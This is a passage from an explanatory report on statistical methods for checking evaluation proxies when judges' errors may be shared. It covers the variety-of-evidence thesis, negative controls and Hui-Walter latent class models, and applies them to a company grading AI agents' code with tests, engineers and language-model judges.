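and one report from each of two independent instruments favours it by

$$\left(1+\frac{r}{a(1-r)}\right)^2\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

Two positive reports from a single instrument give more support than one from each of two instruments whenever $(1-a)(1-r)$ exceeds one half. With $r=a=0.2$, for example, the single instrument's reports favour the hypothesis by 7.25 to 1, compared with 5.06 to 1 for two instruments. A randomiser that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two, so two positive reports are evidence that the instrument works. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, they raise the probability that the instrument is reliable from 20 to 76 per cent.

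Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science are rarely randomisers. An economist who computes the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same number, even if the correlation has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source has a fixed bias towards either positive or negative reports. The chance of a single positive report is the same as before, but repeating the measurement adds nothing:

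| Positive reports ($r=a=0.2$) | Unreliable sources randomise | Unreliable sources have a fixed bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2.25 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Two from one source | 7.25 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |
| Two from independent sources | 5.06 to 1 | 5.06 to 1 |

When biases are fixed, two fully independent sources always give more support than one source used twice. The language model that repeated 98.2 per cent of its verdicts in Im's study is much closer to Claveau's biased source than to a randomiser, so the company would learn almost nothing about the proxy by running it again.

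Real sources are often only partly independent. Claveau's example is the OPERA experiment, which appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. Another group, ICARUS, used a different detector but the same neutrino beam from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A measurement by ICARUS could therefore expose a fault in the OPERA detector, but not necessarily one in the beam. The official explanation turned out to be a detector fault. When Claveau extended the model to cover degrees of independence, exceptions reappeared, but only if each source had less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable.

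These exceptions may result from how Claveau measured partial independence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that the measure is inconsistent and shows that the exceptions disappear with a simpler one. But Landes does not claim to have vindicated the thesis. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, had found that exceptions also occur in a model where reliable sources sometimes err and unreliable ones are biased towards positive reports.

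Another exception doesn't depend on partial independence. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives an example in which a hypothesis has two testable consequences. Each has a 33 per cent chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. One source, with a 75 per cent chance of being reliable, reports on both. Its first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79, but a positive report on the other consequence lowers it to 0.67, because both consequences are unlikely to hold and a bias towards positive reports becomes the more likely explanation. Asking the source about the first consequence again would have left the probability at 0.79.

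Claveau and Grenier call the thesis an "exception-prone rule of thumb". That is fair for variety in general, but the company most needs sources that fail for different reasons. In Claveau and Grenier's model, two sources with fully independent reasons for failing always give more support than one, whether the two report on the same consequence or on different ones. The company can therefore be more confident of gaining from a judge with different faults than from asking the same judge a wider range of questions.

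### Bounds on the shared error

A company that can't eliminate shared error can still work out how much it would matter. In the example where a sound and a mediocre proxy both had a correlation of 0.569 with the grades, the true agreement was

$$\rho=0.9-0.5c.$$

If the company has reason to believe that $c$ is between 0 and 0.3, it can infer that $\rho$ is between 0.75 and 0.90. Even with no idea of $c$, it knows that $\rho$ is at least 0.4, because $c$ can't exceed 1.

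Often the company only needs to know whether $\rho$ is high enough. If it would keep the tests as long as $\rho$ is at least 0.7, the shared error $c$ would have to exceed 0.4 to change the decision. Engineers may find it easier to judge whether $c$ could be that high than to estimate its value.

The range from 0.75 to 0.90 reflects only the uncertainty about $c$. With 100 submissions, sampling error extends it by about 0.21 at each end, so the lower limit drops to 0.54 and the upper limit reaches 1. More submissions would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't narrow the original range. The signal shares may also be uncertain. If $R_M$ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of exactly 0.5, the range becomes 0.70 to 1 before accounting for sampling error.

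The bounds also assume that the errors in the grades are unrelated to $U$, the score that submissions would get on average over all the tests the company could have used. A missing requirement in the specification violates this assumption. Let $d$ be the correlation between $U$ and the errors in the grades, and suppose those errors are still unrelated to fitness. Then

$$\rho=0.9-d-0.5c.$$

This kind of bias does twice as much damage as the same amount of $c$. With $d=0.9$ and $c=0$, the tests would be worthless, but the company would still observe a correlation of 0.569. So $\rho$ is guaranteed to be at least 0.4 only if the company can rule out faults that all its possible tests share with its reviewers.

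### Negative controls

The company can measure shared error, instead of guessing its range, by looking for agreement where there should be none. Epidemiologists call this a negative control, and Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen recommended it in 2010 for detecting confounding, in which a common cause makes two things look causally related. OHDSI's *Method Validity* says that others have also recommended it for detecting selection bias and measurement error. It describes a study that tested whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis, and also tested a broken arm, concussion and tonsil removal. Nobody believed that these last three caused multiple sclerosis, but two had a statistically significant association with it, which suggested that the study was biased.

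Suppose the company's proxy is a language model's quality score, with the same signal shares and the same correlation of 0.569 as before. The company produces many versions of its submissions that differ in layout and comment wording but are equally fit to use, then has the model score them and the engineers grade them. Since fitness doesn't vary, any covariance between the scores and the grades must come from shared error, including error that every available judge would share.

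If the errors vary among these versions as they do among ordinary submissions, the company can also correct for them. Take units in which the ordinary scores and grades each have a variance of 1, so that their covariance is 0.569. If the covariance among the equally fit versions is 0.253, the part due to true agreement is $0.569-0.253=0.316$, and dividing by $\sqrt{R_PR_M}=0.632$ gives a true agreement of 0.50. (This is the right correction for judging one proxy, although removing shared error can make a ranking of many candidate proxies worse.)

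Correcting for bias requires a much stronger assumption than detecting it. Changes in layout and comments reveal a shared taste in style, but they don't show whether the model and the engineers overlook the same security flaw. The company would need a separate control for each error it suspects. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to define the sources of bias and its expected direction beforehand, which also prevents them from picking a control that happens to show nothing.

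Finding no agreement in a negative control doesn't prove independence. *Negative controls* points out that opposing biases can cancel, and that a bias in the control need not affect the comparison of interest. For instance, the model and the engineers might both rate short comments higher but rate layouts in opposite ways. The covariance could then be close to zero among the altered versions but not among ordinary submissions, where layout varies less. Careless grading by the engineers would also bring the covariance close to zero. The company can guard against careless grading with a positive control, such as submissions with planted faults that a competent reviewer should catch.

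### Latent class models

When verdicts are simply pass or fail, latent class models can estimate the accuracy of both measures even if no one knows which cases are good. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to do this with two medical tests and two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each test has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, and each population has its own proportion of ill people, which makes six unknowns. In each population, the proportions of the four possible combinations of results must add up to 1, so only three are independent. Two populations therefore give six equations for the six unknowns.

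The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the tests' errors are independent of each other among ill people and among healthy people. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in that "ill" and "healthy" are swapped, so the analyst has to assume that the tests are better than chance to choose between them.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the other 3.1 per cent. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent, respectively. The similarity is encouraging, but these patients came from the same sanatorium study, so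 the two sets of estimates may share data.

The independence of the two tests is harder to accept. Hui and Walter considered the assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example were skin tests. A patient whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both. The culture results suggest that any such dependence distorted the estimated false-negative rates only slightly, but they provide no check on the false-positive rates.

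For the company, the two tests would be its automated tests and its engineers, and the two populations would be the submissions of two agents. Suppose 30 per cent of one agent's submissions are good and 70 per cent of the other's, and the automated tests and the engineers are each wrong about 20 per cent of good submissions and 20 per cent of bad ones. The table shows what the method would estimate from unlimited data.

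| Correlation between the judges' errors | Estimated error rate of each judge | Estimated shares of good code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 30% and 70% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 35% and 65% |
| 1 | 0% | 38% and 62% |

If the judges always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the method estimates an error rate of zero for both. The model fits the data exactly in every row because it has six unknowns with which to match six proportions, so a good fit does not show that the errors are independent. Vacek analysed the effect of such dependence in 1985. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2006) derives explicit formulas for three tests and says that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when the errors are dependent.

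Adding a third judge can make the result more misleading. Suppose half the submissions are good, and two language models and an engineer each judge 20 per cent of them wrongly. The language models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and are independent of the engineer's. A latent class model that assumes all three judges err independently would estimate error rates of 9 per cent for each language model and 28 per cent for the engineer, because it counts the language models' agreement as evidence of accuracy and the engineer's disagreement with them as evidence of error. A company that weighted its judges by these estimates would give the least weight to the engineer, the only judge whose errors are independent of the others'.

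The assumption of equal error rates may fail too. Fiedler's AI judge separated right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for another, and the company's judges may likewise assess one agent's code more accurately than another's. Such problems may be why Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005), in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*, suggest using the method more modestly, to judge how far two tests agree rather than how accurate each one is.

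The company can still use a latent class model if it puts a range on the dependence instead of setting it to zero. In the two-judge example with an error correlation of 0.5, the judges disagree on 16 per cent of submissions. If their error rates are equal and the same for good and bad code, an error rate of $e$ and an error correlation of $k$ must satisfy

$$2e(1-e)(1-k)=0.16.$$

If $k$ is between 0 and 0.5, each judge's error rate is between 9 and 20 per cent. If $k$ could be as high as 0.6, the error rate could be 28 per cent.
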